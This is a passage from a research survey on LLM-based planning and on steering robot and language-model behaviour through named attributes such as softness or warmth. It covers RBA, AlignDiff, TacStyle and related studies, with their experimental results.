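This kind of check is still useful for agents that act as they go. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) described tasks in English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. When agents acted step by step, and one impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. Acting step by step did not have to be harder,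 because an agent could have worked out a full plan first and then followed it. Most agents acted without checking the current state. The study included older and smaller models, and stronger ones would probably do better.

The agents were also poor at noticing impossible tasks, doing so in under 10% of attempts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a pattern that may help explain this. In open models with up to 27 billion parameters, greater size and longer reasoning improved judgments about single actions but did little for judgments about which situations an agent could ever reach. A classical planner can sometimes prove that no plan exists, so the robot's owner would know that either the request or the world model needs changing.

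Another reason to keep the planner is that it needs less computing power. The classical planners in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) therefore favor using language models to generate planners that rarely need a language model when they run. Jendrik Seipp, who worked on the comparison, made a similar case in an invited talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026).

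However, better language models may make the second route more attractive for a household robot than it was in 2023. GPT-4's plans followed the order of the cutlery and usually kept knives off toasters, but they broke too many physical rules. A model that searches as well as a classical planner could keep those advantages while making fewer mistakes, and VAL could catch any remaining violations of the written rules.

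## Adjusting how an agent behaves through named attributes

The owner of a household robot could keep knives off the toaster by adding a fact to the robot's goal. Heavy footsteps at night are harder to fix because no fact in the world model describes them, but she knows which quality should change and in which direction. Guan and colleagues argue in the attributes paper that many requests are like this, neither fully explicit nor purely tacit. Their method lets her ask for "softer" or "smaller steps".

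Basu, Singhal and Dragan had already tried to get more out of each answer in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) by adding questions about particular features to ordinary comparisons. Their robots learned people's preferences faster, both in simulation and with real users. Guan and colleagues go further by having a program learn from examples what a quality looks like, then letting people turn that quality up or down. Guan and colleagues call such qualities relative behavioral attributes, or RBAs, and offer two ways to learn them.

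### RBA-Global: a scale for each attribute

Both methods adapt the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for learning from preference comparisons. If a network gives each state $s$ a score $r(s)$, the predicted probability that a person prefers trajectory $\tau^1$ to trajectory $\tau^2$ is

$$P[\tau^1 \succ \tau^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau^1} r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau^1} r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau^2} r(s)}$$

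In RBA-Global, the labels record which clip shows more of a named attribute, not which one somebody likes better. The robot's developers might rank a set of clips from the heaviest walk to the softest. A network then learns a score $f(s, \alpha)$ for each state $s$ and attribute $\alpha$, and the strength of the attribute in a whole trajectory is the sum

$$\zeta(\tau, \alpha) = \sum_{s \in \tau} f(s, \alpha)$$

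This puts every trajectory on one scale for softness and another for step size. But it only measures existing clips. To make the robot walk with a chosen softness, the developers also need a reward function $r(s \mid v)$, where $v$ lists a target score for each attribute.

Training this reward function requires no further human labels. The program picks three clips at random and uses the first clip's scores as the target. It then compares the other two and labels the one with scores closer to the target as better, or skips the pair if they are about equally close. Suppose the target is 5 for softness and 2 for step size. A clip with scores of 4 and 2 is at a distance of 1, and a clip with scores of 5 and 5 is at a distance of 3, so the clip with scores of 4 and 2 should earn the higher reward.

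The owner never sees these numbers. The robot finds her preferred softness by binary search, trying the middle of the remaining range each time. In this invented example, the heaviest walk in the data scores −8, the softest scores 8, and she would be happy with about 5:

| Softness the robot tries | Her response | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Softer | 0 to 8 |
| 4 | Softer | 4 to 8 |
| 6 | Less soft | 4 to 6 |
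| 5 | That's fine | |

Each request halves the range, so a few are usually enough, but this can also make a mistake hard to undo. If she had said "less soft" by accident when the robot tried 4, the search would have continued between 0 and 4 and never reached 5.

### RBA-Local: one small change at a time

RBA-Local's reward function takes the trajectory the robot has just shown, an attribute and a direction of change, and does not use the scale. For training, developers supply pairs of clips in which the second shows the smallest noticeable change in one attribute, such as a slightly softer walk with the same step size. The reward function learns to score the second clip above others drawn at random, most of which change the attribute too much or too little, or change something else.

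RBA-Local has the advantage of handling one attribute at a time, and it could in principle cover any number of them. RBA-Global needs a target for every attribute at once, so each new attribute adds a target. But RBA-Local is slower for the owner, because a big change takes many small steps. It is also harder for the developers. They can rank almost any varied set of clips for RBA-Global, but RBA-Local needs carefully matched pairs, and people may disagree about what counts as a minimal change.

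### Results in four simulated domains

Guan and colleagues tested nine attributes in four domains:

- **Walker:** the step size and softness of a two-legged robot
- **Manipulator:** the speed and instability of an arm lifting an object
- **Lane-Change:** how sharply a car steers and how far it is from the car behind when it starts to change lanes
- **Snake:** the speed, body compression and bend width of a crawling snake

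In each domain, they chose 20 target behaviors that were not in the training data. A trial succeeded if the agent came close enough to the target within 500 responses. The tolerance divided each attribute's range into roughly five to ten levels. The table gives the success rate and the average number of responses in successful trials.

| Domain | RBA-Global | RBA-Local | Preference comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
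| Walker | 100%, 3.75 | 95%, 5.47 | 100%, 84.6 |
| Manipulator | 100%, 2.8 | 70%, 12.23 | 60%, 159.5 |
| Lane-Change | 95%, 3.95 | 70%, 7.07 | 100%, 162.3 |
| Snake | 85%, 4.17 | 55%, 6.45 | 5%, no average |

RBA-Global needed far fewer responses than preference comparisons in every domain and was less reliable only in Lane-Change, where it missed one target. RBA-Local also needed few responses when it succeeded, but it missed six Lane-Change targets that preference comparisons eventually reached. When the network received a numerical encoding of each attribute's name instead of its position in a list, RBA-Local's success rate rose to 90% in Lane-Change and 80% in Manipulator. Each domain had only 20 targets, so differences of this size are not very reliable.

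A stricter test used a tolerance five to ten times tighter. Depending on the domain, RBA-Global then succeeded in 55% to 80% of trials, RBA-Local in 25% to 45%, and preference comparisons in 5% to 35%. The test required smaller changes than RBA-Local's training pairs contained, which helps explain its drop.

Both methods had more trouble near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one Walker trial, RBA-Global raised the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the robot's steps did not lengthen and the search stalled. Guan and colleagues checked the two learned parts separately and found that the strength scores were still accurate at the extremes, but the reward function was weak. It has to rank trajectories correctly for practically any combination of targets. RBA-Local sometimes repeated the behavior it was supposed to change.

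### What the labels cost

The table leaves out the developers' work. To learn two attributes, RBA-Global needed about 200 labeled trajectories and RBA-Local about 200 pairs. RBA-Global saved about 81 responses per use in Walker and 158 in Lane-Change relative to preference comparisons. If labeling one trajectory takes as much effort as one response, the total effort saved exceeds the labeling effort by the third use in Walker and the second in Lane-Change.

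That is probably too generous, because RBA-Global learns from the order of the clips. Sorting 200 clips by comparing pairs takes roughly 1,250 comparisons, or 2,500 for two attributes. With that many, the method would break even around the 31st use in Walker and the 16th in Lane-Change. The number needed is likely somewhere in between, since the method can also learn from an incomplete set of ranked pairs. A company with thousands of customers would easily make up for the initial labeling, but an owner who wanted to teach her robot a new word might not.

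Guan and colleagues also tried to avoid labeling altogether by using an existing program that finds patterns in recorded behavior. The program grouped similar-looking clips but did not put them in any meaningful order.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that no people took part as users. Hand-coded measures supplied the feedback, and for softness these were the speed at which the robot's feet moved and landed. A formula is more consistent than a person, who might call the same walk soft one day and heavy the next. Someone had also been able to write a usable definition of softness. The learning methods never saw that definition, but the experiment still doesn't show how they would handle a quality that nobody can define.

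### Attributes judged by people

The following year, a group led by researchers at Tianjin University tested several attributes in *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), including "humanness", which is hard to write into a reward function for a humanoid. The group paid 100 crowdworkers to compare three-second clips of simulated robots and collected 4,000 labels for each of three robots.

Dong and colleagues objected that the earlier method's reward function scores single moments, although many qualities only show over a whole trajectory. Guan and colleagues had run into this problem with the unsteady arm, where they combined five consecutive states into one so that the network could detect instability. Dong and colleagues also objected that the agent needs retraining whenever the user wants something new. The agent can avoid retraining by picking the highest-scoring behavior from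 a set it already has, but this limits it to those behaviors.

AlignDiff instead measures attributes over whole trajectories and uses a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a trajectory. The user sets target strengths for chosen attributes, and the model generates several candidate trajectories. The program picks the one closest to the targets, and the robot carries out the first step of that trajectory before planning again. To request different behavior, the user only changes the targets.

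In a test, 424 people watched sets of three videos showing one attribute at weak, medium and strong levels, and tried to put them in order. Random guessing would be right about one time in six. When AlignDiff had learned from human labels, people sorted 85% of all sets correctly, and 83% of those for humanness. With labels that a script had computed from physical measurements, the overall figure was 74%. With human labels, what Dong and colleagues call an improved version of RBA scored 25%. But that version could not control the humanoid at all, so the gap may reflect how they trained the agent as much as the idea of an attribute-based reward.

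These evaluators judged videos but did not adjust a robot. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) is closer to what a robot's owner would do. Users gave feedback such as "the robot should move faster", and the robot learned a reward function from it. This feedback worked better than preference comparisons and took less time, and most users favored it. The result supports the central claim of the attributes paper, though with a different learning method.

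### When nobody has named the problem

Attributes help only after someone has noticed what is wrong. A robot told to hand over scissors may hold them out point first, and few people would think to warn against this in advance. Guan, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model that interprets images could notice such problems in *Task Success is not Enough* (2024). Valmeekam did not take part in this study.

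They collected 175 videos of household tasks, most of them filmed with a hand-operated grabber that looks like a robot's gripper, and built 114 test cases. Each case paired a video showing an undesirable way to reach the goal with one showing a proper way. OpenAI's GPT-4V identified 69% of the problems that people had marked, and 62% of its criticisms were valid. It was nearly useless for deciding when a behavior was good enough, because it found fault with 94% of the good videos.

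GPT-4V's main weakness was recognizing what had happened in the videos. When people described the videos in words, GPT-4 located and explained the problem in 110 of the 114 cases. When people told GPT-4V which of the events it criticized had not happened, the share of valid criticisms rose to 98%, although it caught slightly fewer real problems. The tests date from January 2024, so they are a poor guide to how well current models recognize events in videos.

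Even a valid criticism may not make clear what the robot should do instead. In one trial, GPT-4V flagged that pasta sauce had dripped onto the counter as the robot moved a spoon from a jar to a bowl. The program controlling the robot changed the spoon's path, but it should have let the sauce drip back into the jar first. An attribute request avoids this problem because the system has already learned which movements count as "softer".

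### Named attributes in 2025 and 2026

The closest recent successor for robots needs far fewer labels. In *TacStyle*, Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on demonstrations of wiping a table or folding a T-shirt. A network places each demonstration on a line so that the distance between two points matches how much the movements differ. People label only the two ends, such as "gentle" and "firm". A language model then turns a request into a point on the line, moving 10% to 20% of the line's length for "slightly more" and 30% to 40% for "much more". Users can therefore say how big a change they want, which they can't do with RBA's simple "more" or "less".

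Robots that had learned directly from verbal labels matched this accuracy only when every style in the data had a label. But Robledo and colleagues handled one attribute at a time, in tasks where the demonstrations differed mainly in that attribute, and they again used a language model to simulate the user. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (October 2026) deals with several attributes at once, giving robots separate settings for six measured qualities. The researchers started with eight, but for each task they dropped two that either didn't respond to the settings or conflicted with the task.

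Guan and colleagues suggested that the same approach could adjust a chatbot's tone, and settings like this are now widely used. ChatGPT users can choose "More", "Default" or "Less" for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, according to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. OpenAI announced these options in December 2025, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

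Finer control also seems to help. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let people turn phrases in a prompt, such as "funny", into sliders and other controls. Twelve participants tried to reproduce texts with four specified qualities. On average, they achieved 3.61 of the four qualities with these controls and 3.31 with ordinary prompts, a modest but statistically significant difference.

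A slider is useful only if its positions correspond to predictable differences in behavior. Words can be a poor way to set those positions. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), telling an agent to be "barely risky" had no effect on its choices in a lottery, while "slightly risky" made it take extreme risks. Adjusting the model's internal activity gave much finer control. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar technique to let researchers request a trait at a strength from 0 to 100. The average result was within about 6 points of the request, but only 14 to 22 of 28 requested levels were achievable, depending on the model.

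Changing one attribute without disturbing the others is harder. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rewrite texts and measured four qualities, including formality and length. Even strong models often changed qualities that the request hadn't mentioned. Extra training reduced these side effects but did not remove them.

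Setting two attributes together can also weaken control over each. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, requested stories with different levels of humor and measured how well the stories' ranking by humor matched the levels requested, where 1 is a perfect match. When they also specified a level of persuasiveness, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.36 for an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.92 to 0.90 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The problem may therefore be smaller in today's best models, which neither study tested.

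Having separate names for attributes doesn't guarantee that a model can vary them separately. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes an attempt to adjust five traits of an AI agent, including persistence, deference and eagerness to use tools. The adjustments that worked mostly changed the same thing, how readily the agent acted on its own instead of asking the user for help.
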